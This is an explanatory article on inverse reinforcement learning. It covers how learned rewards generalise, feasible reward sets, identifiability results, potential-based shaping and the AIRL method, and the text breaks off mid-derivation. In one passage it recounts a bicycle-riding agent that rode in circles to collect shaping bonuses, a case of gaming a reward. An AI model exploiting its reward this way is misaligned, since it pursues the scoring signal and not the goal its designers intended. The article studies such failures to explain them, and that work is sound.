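# How learned reward functions generalise to unseen situations when the reward is ambiguous or misleading

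## Learning a reward from behaviour in order to act in new situations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. From recorded behaviour, usually demonstrations by a skilled person, it produces a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number that is higher for whatever the demonstrator seems to favour. An ordinary planning or learning algorithm can then use that reward to act in situations nobody demonstrated. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including route prediction for taxis and helicopter aerobatics, with a reward built from 24 features of an expert pilot's flying. The largest published use known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps, where a model of route preferences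 with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, but some of them lead to bad actions when the situation changes.

### The problem and its inverse

A driver records laps on a closed test track, and the recordings will later be used to train a car to drive in the city. At each moment, the *state* $s$ describes the car's position and speed and the positions of other cars. The driver chooses an *action* $a$, such as braking or turning the wheel. The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s,a)$, or transition law, give the probability that this action in this state leads to the next state $s'$; ice and dry tarmac have different dynamics. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is a number that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma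 = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor, with a distribution over starting states, make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the discounted reward it collects on average:

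$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\Big].$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value, $V^*(s)$, in every state. It helps to have a score for single actions too. The optimal Q-value is what the driver gets by taking action $a$ now and driving optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

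Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy $\pi$ given a reward function $R$. The inverse problem is to find an $R$ that explains a given $\pi$ or, more often, a small set of demonstrations of it, such as driven laps. The *true reward* is the one the demonstrator pursues, which the learner never observes. The *learned reward* is the one the learner infers and then optimises.

### Why not just copy the driver?

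The obvious alternative is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the laps as labelled examples and trains a model to predict the driver's action from the state, without learning a reward. The cloned driver learns how far to turn the wheel at a given bend, but on a wet road the same turn sends the car along a different path. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to its training dynamics, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to dynamics the learner has not seen. The reward "stay on the road and hit nothing" still makes sense in the rain, and a planner that knows how wet tyres behave can use it to work out new steering.

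Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the inverse problem in 2000, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng (2004) repeated the phrase in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and described it as a presupposition underlying the whole field of reinforcement learning. "Presupposition" seems the right word, since the claim has good arguments behind it but its parts are unevenly supported.

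There is direct evidence for "succinct". Abbeel and Ng built grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a positive reward. Moves failed at random 30% of the time. A learner that inferred region weights from an expert's trajectories came close to the expert's performance after seeing only a few trajectories. A learner that copied the expert's action in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed far more, because it had to learn something about every cell rather than just the 64 regions. But both learners were tested in the same grid where the expert had moved, so the experiment did not test whether the reward was "transferable".

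The case for transfer rests mostly on argument. Arora and Doshi point out that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays the same. If the new environment has extra states, the learner may only need to extend the reward to cover them. Economists use the same reasoning to predict the effect of a law with no precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so economists cannot observe the effect of a lower tax directly in past data. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. The method works only if the estimated preferences are the real ones, and not just some preferences that fit behaviour under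 the existing tax.

### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a *behaviour model*, an assumed rule that links the demonstrator's reward to their actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three models in common use.

The oldest takes the demonstrator to be *exactly optimal*. Only the best actions ever occur:

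$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\ \text{ only if }\ a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a').$$

This is brittle, because one clumsy corner rules out every reward under which that corner was a mistake.

The *soft-optimal* model, also known as maximum causal entropy, assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping actions varied:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

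The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero when the policy always picks one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature $\alpha>0$ sets how much variety is worth. The solution is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V^{\text{soft}}(s)}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where $Q^{\text{soft}}$ obeys the same recursion as $Q^*$ with $V^{\text{soft}}$ in place of $V^*$. Better actions are more likely and none has probability zero, so an occasional bad corner counts as weak evidence and not as a refutation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of the problem, and Villin and colleagues still treat it as the standard setting for theory.

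Econometricians derived the same choice probabilities from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that in their models the person chooses the best action using information the observer lacks, so the choices look random to the observer.

The third model, *Boltzmann-rational*, also makes good actions exponentially more likely, but it plugs in the ordinary optimal Q-values:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

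The last two formulas look similar, but a small example shows how they differ. Suppose the driver reaches a fork where the left branch leads to a single road worth 1, and the right branch leads to a junction with two roads, each worth 1. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and no discounting, both branches have $Q^*=1$, so a Boltzmann-rational driver splits evenly. A soft-optimal driver also values having a choice of roads, so the right branch is worth $1+\log 2$ and gets probability two thirds. If a learner saw two drivers in three turn right, it would infer no preference between the roads under the soft-optimal model, but a preference for the right-hand side under the Boltzmann model, even though the observed behaviour is the same.

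### Matching features is enough for imitation

A separate reward for every state is rarely workable, so most methods compute the reward from *features*, measurable properties such as the lane the car is in or the distance to the next car. In the linear case that Abbeel and Ng studied, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the vector of $k$ features and $w$ the vector of weights. The value of a policy then splits into two parts:

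$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, which are roughly how much of each feature the policy encounters, with later encounters discounted. For any reward that is linear in these features, $\mu(\pi)$ determines the policy's expected return.

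Now let $\mu_E$ be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ with $\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$. If the true weights $w^*$ have length at most one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|w^*\!\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^*\!\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The inequality holds for every admissible $w^*$, so the learner does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward without having to identify that reward.

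Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between two steps. It picks the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below $\varepsilon$, at which point a mixture of the policies it has found matches the expert. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$, $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough. This number depends on the number of features, $k$, but not on the number of states.

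The weights are by-products, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. For example, if the car on the test track had a feature for striking a pedestrian, that entry of $\mu$ would be zero for every policy, because the track has no pedestrians. The feature's weight would be multiplied by zero, so weights of $-1$, $0$ and $+0.5$ would all fit the laps equally well.

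Something similar happened in their own driving simulator. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policy reproduced every style. In one style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into any that were in the way. The natural weight for collisions in that style would be zero, but the learned weight was 0.0094, slightly in favour of them. This weight should be interpreted cautiously, because nine other features described the distance to the nearest car and also affected how the reward treated other cars. The collision weight made no difference on the simulated highway because the weight for the middle lane was much larger, at 0.8126, but it would be a poor weight to use for driving in a city.

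The guarantee also applies only to imitation in the setting where the demonstrations took place, because feature expectations depend on the dynamics and starting states as well as the policy. A policy that matches the expert on the track may not match what the expert would have done elsewhere.

### What counts as a new situation

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts methods for generalisation by which part of the decision process they vary, such as the states, the transition probabilities or the rewards. In IRL, the true reward usually stays fixed while other things change. Three kinds of change are worth distinguishing because they place different requirements on the learned reward.

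*New states* are ones the demonstrator never visited, such as a zebra crossing. A reward stored as a table has no entry for them, while a reward computed from features gives them a value whose accuracy depends on the weights of the features present there.

With *new dynamics*, the states may all be familiar, but the same actions lead to different outcomes. For example, a driver on a dry track can always avoid both the ditch and the car in front, so the laps don't show which is worse to hit. If the track is icy, the driver may have to choose between them.

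In *new combinations of features*, the demonstrations contain each feature but never this combination. On the track, driving in the middle lane is equivalent to keeping away from the kerb, but the two can conflict in a street with parked cars. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) study a closely related case in *ConTraIRL* and report that reward transfer is unreliable when the learner has seen the goal and the dynamics separately but not together.

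A real move from track to city involves all three, of course.

### Measuring success

Arora and Doshi conclude that a learned reward should be scored by comparing the value of the policy it produces with the value of the expert's policy, both computed with the true reward. Comparing the learned and true rewards directly is a poor test. They note that rescaling a reward or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour. Counting the states where the learned policy disagrees with the expert's also fails, since a single wrong action may ruin the task.

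*Regret*, or suboptimality, does this for a new environment. Write $R^*$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the learned one and $\pi_P(\hat R)$ for the policy that is optimal for $\hat R$ under dynamics $P$. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\hat R,P)=V_P^{*}(R^*)-V_P^{\pi_P(\hat R)}(R^*).$$

The first term is the highest value any policy can achieve under $P$, measured by the true reward. The second is the value the learner's policy achieves, measured the same way. Villin and colleagues use this quantity, with the entropy bonus included in both values, and judge a reward by its worst regret over a set of possible dynamics. Computing regret requires the true reward, so it is useful in theory and in experiments where the researcher wrote the reward, but a carmaker with only the laps cannot calculate it.

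Suppose the true reward for a car is $-1$ per second of travel and $-1000$ for striking a pedestrian, and the learned reward has the same time penalty but no penalty for striking a pedestrian. On the track, where there are no pedestrians, both rewards give every policy the same value, so regret is zero. In the city, the car can drive through a crowded crossing in 20 seconds with a 5% chance of hitting someone, or take a 30-second detour. The crossing scores higher under the learned reward, $-20$ against $-30$. Under the true reward its expected value is $-20-50=-70$, while the detour is still worth $-30$, so the regret is 40.

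### Ambiguous, misleading, deceptive

Two different things went wrong in that example. The first is that the reward was *ambiguous*, because several rewards fitted the laps but implied different behaviour in the city. Skalse and Abate give the everyday version, that people can have more than one reason for doing the same thing. Ambiguity in this sense depends on the data and on the behaviour model, and the learner can know about it before anything bad happens. A numerical difference between rewards is not enough to make the reward ambiguous. For an exactly optimal demonstrator, doubling the reward changes no decision in any situation, so failing to tell a reward from its double does no harm.

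The reward the learner chose was also *misleading*, because it fitted the situations in the data but optimising it elsewhere produced behaviour that scored badly under the true reward. Whether a reward is misleading depends on where it will be used, so it cannot be determined from the laps alone. A learner facing an ambiguous reward may still be lucky and pick a harmless candidate.

Some writers use "deceptive" to mean misleading, but the term has no settled meaning. It can also describe a demonstrator who misleads on purpose, such as a driver who hides a preference from whoever is recording. In research on exploration, a deceptive reward draws a learner towards a local optimum through small early gains that lead away from a much larger reward, as in a maze where the path that heads straight for the exit is a dead end. The search fails there even though the reward is known and correct, so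 the problem differs from inferring the wrong reward.

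## Why one behaviour fits many rewards

In a small enough world, we can write down every reward that fits a demonstration. One such world has three rooms in a row, L, M and R. At each step, the agent stays put or moves to a neighbouring room, and receives a reward that depends only on the room it is in at the time. An expert starts in M, walks to R and stays there. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose M is empty and R contains food worth 1 per step. Room L might contain a pit, worth −10 per step, or a snack, worth 0.9. In the order (L, M, R), the *pit reward* is (−10, 0, 1) and the *snack reward* is (0.9, 0, 1). Under either reward, walking to R and staying there has a value of 9, and staying in M has a value of 0. Walking to L and staying there has a value of −90 with the pit and 8.1 with the snack. An optimal expert therefore goes to R in both cases, so both rewards explain the walk.

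Now someone locks the door to R. The pit reward recommends staying in M, and the snack reward recommends going to L. If the learner inferred the snack reward but the pit is real, it walks into L and collects −10 on every step after the first:

$$0+0.9\times\frac{-10}{1-0.9}=-90.$$

Staying in M would have scored 0, so the regret is 90. The opposite mistake, staying in M when L holds a snack, has a regret of only 8.1.

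More data would not have helped. Even if the expert walked from M to R a million times, we would learn nothing about L except that it is no better than R.

### The condition for a reward to fit

Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Write the reward as a vector $r$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ everywhere. The values of the expert's policy satisfy $v=r+\gamma P_\pi v$, which gives $v=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r$. The policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would improve it. The occupant collects the current room's reward whatever it does next, so only the value of the next state matters, and the requirement is $P_\pi v\ge P_a v$. Substituting for $v$ gives

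$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every action }a,$$

where the inequality must hold in every state.

If $r$ is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds. Someone who gets nothing from any room does equally well whatever they do, so every policy is optimal and the all-zero reward fits every expert.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the *feasible set* as the rewards under which the expert's return equals the best available, and treats them all as equally plausible. Other models of the expert's behaviour give different sets. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) tabulates several of these sets, including one for an expert whose return is known to be at most $t$ below the best.

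For the three rooms, suppose the learner knows the whole policy, including that the expert would walk right if it started in L. The condition then reduces to two inequalities:

$$r_R\ge r_M,\qquad r_L\le 0.1\,r_M+0.9\,r_R.$$

The snack reward lies on the boundary. If the learner sees only the walk from M to R, the second inequality loosens to $r_L\le r_R$.

The feasible set is unbounded in two ways. First, multiplying a feasible reward by any positive number gives another feasible reward. Second, even if we fix the scale by setting the reward for M to 0 and for R to 1, $r_L$ can be arbitrarily negative, such as −10 or −10 million. The regret from wrongly entering L after the door is locked therefore has no upper limit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a bounded set only because they assume a minimum and a maximum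 reward.

When the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, the ambiguity is easy to count. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a recipe for building every feasible reward in tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, the Bellman equation gives the corresponding formula:

$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-c(s,a).$$

A reward that fits the expert's policy is determined by a value $V(s)$ for each state, which can be any number, and a penalty $c(s,a)$ for each action in each state, which is zero for the expert's actions and non-negative for the rest. With $n$ states, $k$ actions and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, there are $n$ values and $n(k-1)$ penalties to choose. That makes $nk$ numbers in total, the same as the number of entries in the reward table. So even a complete record of the policy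 only rules out negative penalties and does not reduce the dimension of the space of possible rewards.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) criticises the feasible set for treating membership as all or nothing. Both (1.01, 0, 1) and (10, 0, 1) fail the condition for the three rooms because they make L better than R, but the expert's walk falls only 0.09 short of the best policy under the first reward and 81 short under the second. The paper proposes grading rewards by how compatible they are with the demonstrations, which seems sensible when the demonstrator is a person, since people are rarely exactly optimal.

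### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of it is the harmless matter of units mentioned earlier, such as doubling every reward or adding 5 to every room.

Some of the ambiguity comes from states the expert never reaches. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that an optimal expert's trajectories barely constrain the reward in those states. The only restriction is that the reward must not make entering them better than what the expert does. In the three rooms, this means L can be no better than R.

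Ambiguity remains even when the expert visits every state, because there are comparisons it never faced. Suppose the recordings include an expert who starts in L and walks right. That lowers the upper limit on $r_L$ from 1 to 0.9 but leaves both the pit and the snack possible, because the expert has still never had to choose between L and M with R unavailable. Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze. An agent takes the shortest path to a cell $x$ from wherever it starts, and the learner sees its action in every cell. Another cell, $y$, may be worthless, or it may hold a smaller prize that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to $x$ passes through it. The agent's behaviour is the same either way. This source of ambiguity looks the most dangerous for transfer, because new situations often lack the usual best option.

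The last source is potential shaping, which adds reward in one place and takes it back in another without changing the optimal policies under fixed dynamics. It corresponds to the free choice of $V$ in the recipe above. In the three rooms, a designer could add 4.5 to the reward for every step that ends in M and subtract 5 for every step that begins there. Every policy's return from M would then fall by exactly 5, so the ranking of policies would stay the same.

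### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into *representational* and *experimental* unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability is ambiguity between *behaviourally equivalent* rewards, which have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. No experiment on an optimal agent can separate such rewards, and Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, much like the choice between dollars and cents. Experimental unidentifiability is the remaining ambiguity, between rewards that fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

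Two rewards that depend only on the state are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they match after each is shifted and rescaled so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. The pit reward becomes roughly (0, 0.91, 1), while the snack reward is already in this form at (0.9, 0, 1). They don't match, so the two rewards aren't equivalent and the ambiguity between them is experimental. Locking the door while the expert is in M would show which of the two rewards the expert has.

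The all-zero reward remains feasible after any number of experiments. No algorithm can always recognise it without getting other rewards wrong, because an agent with no preferences may happen to act exactly like an agent that has some. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

Amin and Singh also measured the error in rewards learned from a single environment. Their simulated agent moved around a 10-by-10 maze in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the agent's full policy in one maze and chose a feasible reward using a rule of Ng and Russell's, which favours rewards that make the expert's actions look clearly better than the alternatives. They tried 100 random mazes with a range of settings for the rule. Even with the best settings, the largest error on any cell in a maze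 averaged more than 5. This error is in reward values rather than regret, so we can't tell from it how badly the learner would have acted in another maze.

Choosing further environments is the most direct way to shrink the feasible set, and a later section covers it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that adding worse demonstrators can also shrink the set considerably. Suppose a second person walks from M to L and stays there, and the learner knows that this person's return is at most 5 below the best. With M worth 0 and R worth 1, the best return is 9, so L must be worth at least 4/9, which rules out the pit. This inference requires the learner to know the bound of 5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) continues this line of work, keeping the whole feasible set instead of picking the single most likely reward.

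### When ambiguity does harm

A learner doesn't need to remove all the ambiguity, only the part that affects what it is going to do. Skalse and colleagues make this precise. Let $f(r)$ be what the learner would observe, given unlimited data, if $r$ were the true reward. Let $g(r)$ be what the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy for some building. The data are sufficient for that use exactly when

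$$f(r)=f(r')\ \Longrightarrow\ g(r)=g(r')\qquad\text{for all rewards }r,r'.$$

The same test works with transformations of the reward. Ambiguity does harm only when some transformation changes the result but leaves the data unchanged, so that the learner cannot detect it. For example, changing the value of L from −10 to 0.9 does not change the expert's walk. The change makes no difference to the result if the learner starts in M with the door to R open, but it does if the door is locked.

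Skalse and colleagues show that processing cannot reduce this ambiguity, because anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous as that quantity.

They then work out what can be inferred from different kinds of data. The table lists their main results and those from Skalse's doctoral thesis (2025) on rankings and on experts who show only some of their optimal actions. These results assume that data is unlimited, that the behaviour model is correct, and that the reward is used in the environment where it was learned.

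| Data | What the learner cannot detect | Enough to find an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in each state | Yes | Almost never |
| Optimal policy showing only some optimal actions | Also whether the other actions are equally good or worse | Not in general | Almost never |
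| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of an action without changing its average | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more | Not in general | Not in general |

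An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much the others are worse. Skalse's thesis proves that it doesn't determine how the remaining policies rank, except in a world with one state and two actions. This is because a finite world has finitely many possible patterns of optimal actions but infinitely many rankings of policies. The ranking matters because real training often doesn't reach the optimum. A learner in M that fails to find the way to R has to choose between M and L, just as if the door were locked.

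The difference between the first two rows explains when the all-zero reward can be ruled out. This reward fits Ng and Russell's condition because an indifferent expert may take only one of many equally good actions. If the learner can assume that the expert shows *every* optimal action, then any action the expert never takes must be worse, and a single such action rules out the all-zero reward. Without that assumption, Skalse shows in the thesis, the data may not determine the optimal policies even in the environment where the expert acted. For example, a person who drives the same route to work every day may like another route equally well, or may avoid it because it floods.

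Soft-optimal behaviour reveals much more because the expert's mistakes carry information. Rearranging the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observed frequencies now determine the penalties that were free before, and only the $n$ numbers $V(s)$ remain to be chosen. The frequencies determine just as much under the Boltzmann-rational model, where the numbers are easier to work out by hand. With $\beta=1$, an expert in M would go left 22% of the time if L held the snack, and about once in 63,000 times if it held the pit. That difference would make it easy to tell the snack from the pit. But the result depends on the expert making exactly the kind of mistakes the model assumes. It also depends on unlimited data, since telling a pit worth −10 from one worth −20 would require counting events that almost never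 happen.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses preferences between trajectories, and here too noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. In the standard model, people make more mistakes when two trajectories have similar returns. With $\beta=1$, if someone picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, we can infer that the returns differ by 1. If they always picked the better one, we would learn only the order. Knowing only the order is not enough to choose between uncertain outcomes. If trajectory A is better than B and B is better than C, the returns could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. An even gamble between A and C is worth 5 in both cases, which is worse than B in the first and better than B in the second.

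Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal so much about the reward partly because people can be asked very flexible questions, including how a single step compares with no step at all. If people compare only whole trajectories from a starting state, Skalse and colleagues find that some shaping becomes undetectable again, as does the reward for any transition the agent can never reach. Combining sources helps when each provides information about the reward that the other lacks. However, Skalse and colleagues note that within a single environment, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities.

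The "yes" entries in the table may not hold if the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for entering the rooms have the same average as rewards of 0 and 2, so the expert's behaviour cannot show which pair is correct. If the action later leads to only one of the rooms, the two pairs give it different rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can depend on the next state, the data leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics have changed.

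Lazzati and Metelli object that the test only gives a yes or a no, and that checking it is hard except in simple cases. If the learner already knew that L was worth between −0.01 and 0.01, the test would still fail for the locked building, although the wrong choice would cost at most 0.09. They propose measuring the harm instead:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal F}\ \mathcal L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the feasible set, $x$ is what the learner decides to do and $\mathcal L(r,x)$ is the loss if $r$ is the true reward. This is the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. With M worth 0 and R worth 1, the expert's walk shows only that L is worth at most 1. If the door to R is locked, staying in M can cost at most 9, while any policy that might enter L has no limit on its possible loss. The measure is therefore 9, which is as much as the expert's whole walk to R was worth.

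## Reward shaping and changed dynamics

A learner that observes a soft-optimal expert for long enough can infer almost everything about the expert's reward, except for potential shaping. This ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the expert acted, but it can lead the learner to choose the wrong action when the dynamics change.

### The shaping theorem

Shaping is older than inverse reinforcement learning and began as a training aid. An agent that is rewarded only at a distant goal learns slowly, so a designer adds small bonuses for progress. These bonuses can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards its goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of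 20 to 50 metres, because it received a bonus for the half of each lap that approached the goal and no penalty for the rest.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any bounded function, and add to the reward for each step

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that the optimal policies for $R+F$ are exactly the optimal policies for $R$.

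To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses over the first $T$ steps of any trajectory. Each potential after the first enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The sum therefore telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

With $\gamma<1$, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot influence this term, because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value in state $s$ falls by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their values stay the same. Without discounting, the argument holds only if every trajectory ends in a terminal state with potential 0.

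Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other transformation of the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can produce bad policies in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

### What a soft-optimal expert leaves open

With rewards measured in units of the expert's temperature, so that $\alpha=1$, the previous section's formula for a soft-optimal expert's reward becomes

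$$R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The learner can estimate $\pi$ and the dynamics from data, but it never observes $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the data place no restriction on $V$ at all. Take any function $v$ of the state, put it into the formula in place of $V$, and call the result $R_v$. To see that $v$ really is the soft value function for $R_v$, check the equation that defines soft values:

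$$\log\sum_a\exp\big(R_v(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]\big)=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)}=v(s).$$

When $\gamma<1$, this equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the value function and the observed $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for $R_v$. Every choice of $v$ therefore gives a feasible reward.

Two such rewards, $R_v$ and $R_w$, differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$ with $\Phi=w-v$, which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. So for rewards that depend on the state and action, the remaining ambiguity is exactly the choice of the shaping potential $\Phi$.

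Setting $v=0$ in this family gives the reward $R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is higher for actions the expert is more likely to take. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it is equivalent to behavioural cloning and adds no information about the expert's goal beyond what is already in the policy. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods in effect make this choice, since they treat the value function as constant and the demonstrator as short-sighted.

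### Two buttons

In a small game without discounting, button $a$ leads from the start to room X, and button $b$ leads to room Y. Leaving either room ends the game. The true reward is 1 for leaving X and 0 for everything else. Shaping with a potential of 1 in X and 0 elsewhere adds 1 to the reward when the agent presses $a$ and enters X, and subtracts 1 when it leaves X.

| | Press $a$ | Press $b$ | Leave X | Leave Y |
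|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards give a total of 1 for pressing $a$ and 0 for pressing $b$, so an expert behaves identically under either.

Then someone swaps the wires, so $a$ leads to Y and $b$ leads to X. A learner with the shaped reward still presses $a$, because $a$ has a value of 1 in its table, but it earns a true reward of 0. A learner with the true reward looks at the new wiring, presses $b$ and earns 1.

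The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers a bonus computed from the state the agent actually reaches. A learner that stored "plus 1 for entering X, minus 1 for leaving it" would have switched to $b$ after the swap. The harm comes from crediting the bonus to the button, which builds the old wiring into the reward. Pressing $a$ and entering X always happened together while the expert was playing, so the recordings cannot show which one earned the bonus.

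### Learning the reward and the shaping separately

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, AIRL, that learns the shaping as a separate function and then throws it away. It fits two neural networks, a reward $\hat R(s)$ that sees only the state and a shaping term $h(s)$, and combines them into

$$f(s,s')=\hat R(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s).$$

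Training is a contest between the learner's policy $\pi$ and a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a recorded step came from the expert:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,s')}{\exp f(s,s')+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Each round of training runs the learner's policy in the environment and records its steps. Logistic regression then adjusts $\hat R$ and $h$ so that $D$ is high on the expert's steps and low on the learner's. The policy is trained on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi$, or $f$ plus an entropy bonus. The rounds repeat until the policy behaves like the expert and the classifier does no better than chance.

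At that point $D=\tfrac12$ everywhere, so $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. If $f$ were an unrestricted function of state and action, this would be the end of the story, and the method would have learned the cloning reward. The restriction changes what the networks can do with it. In a deterministic environment,

$$\hat R(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$$

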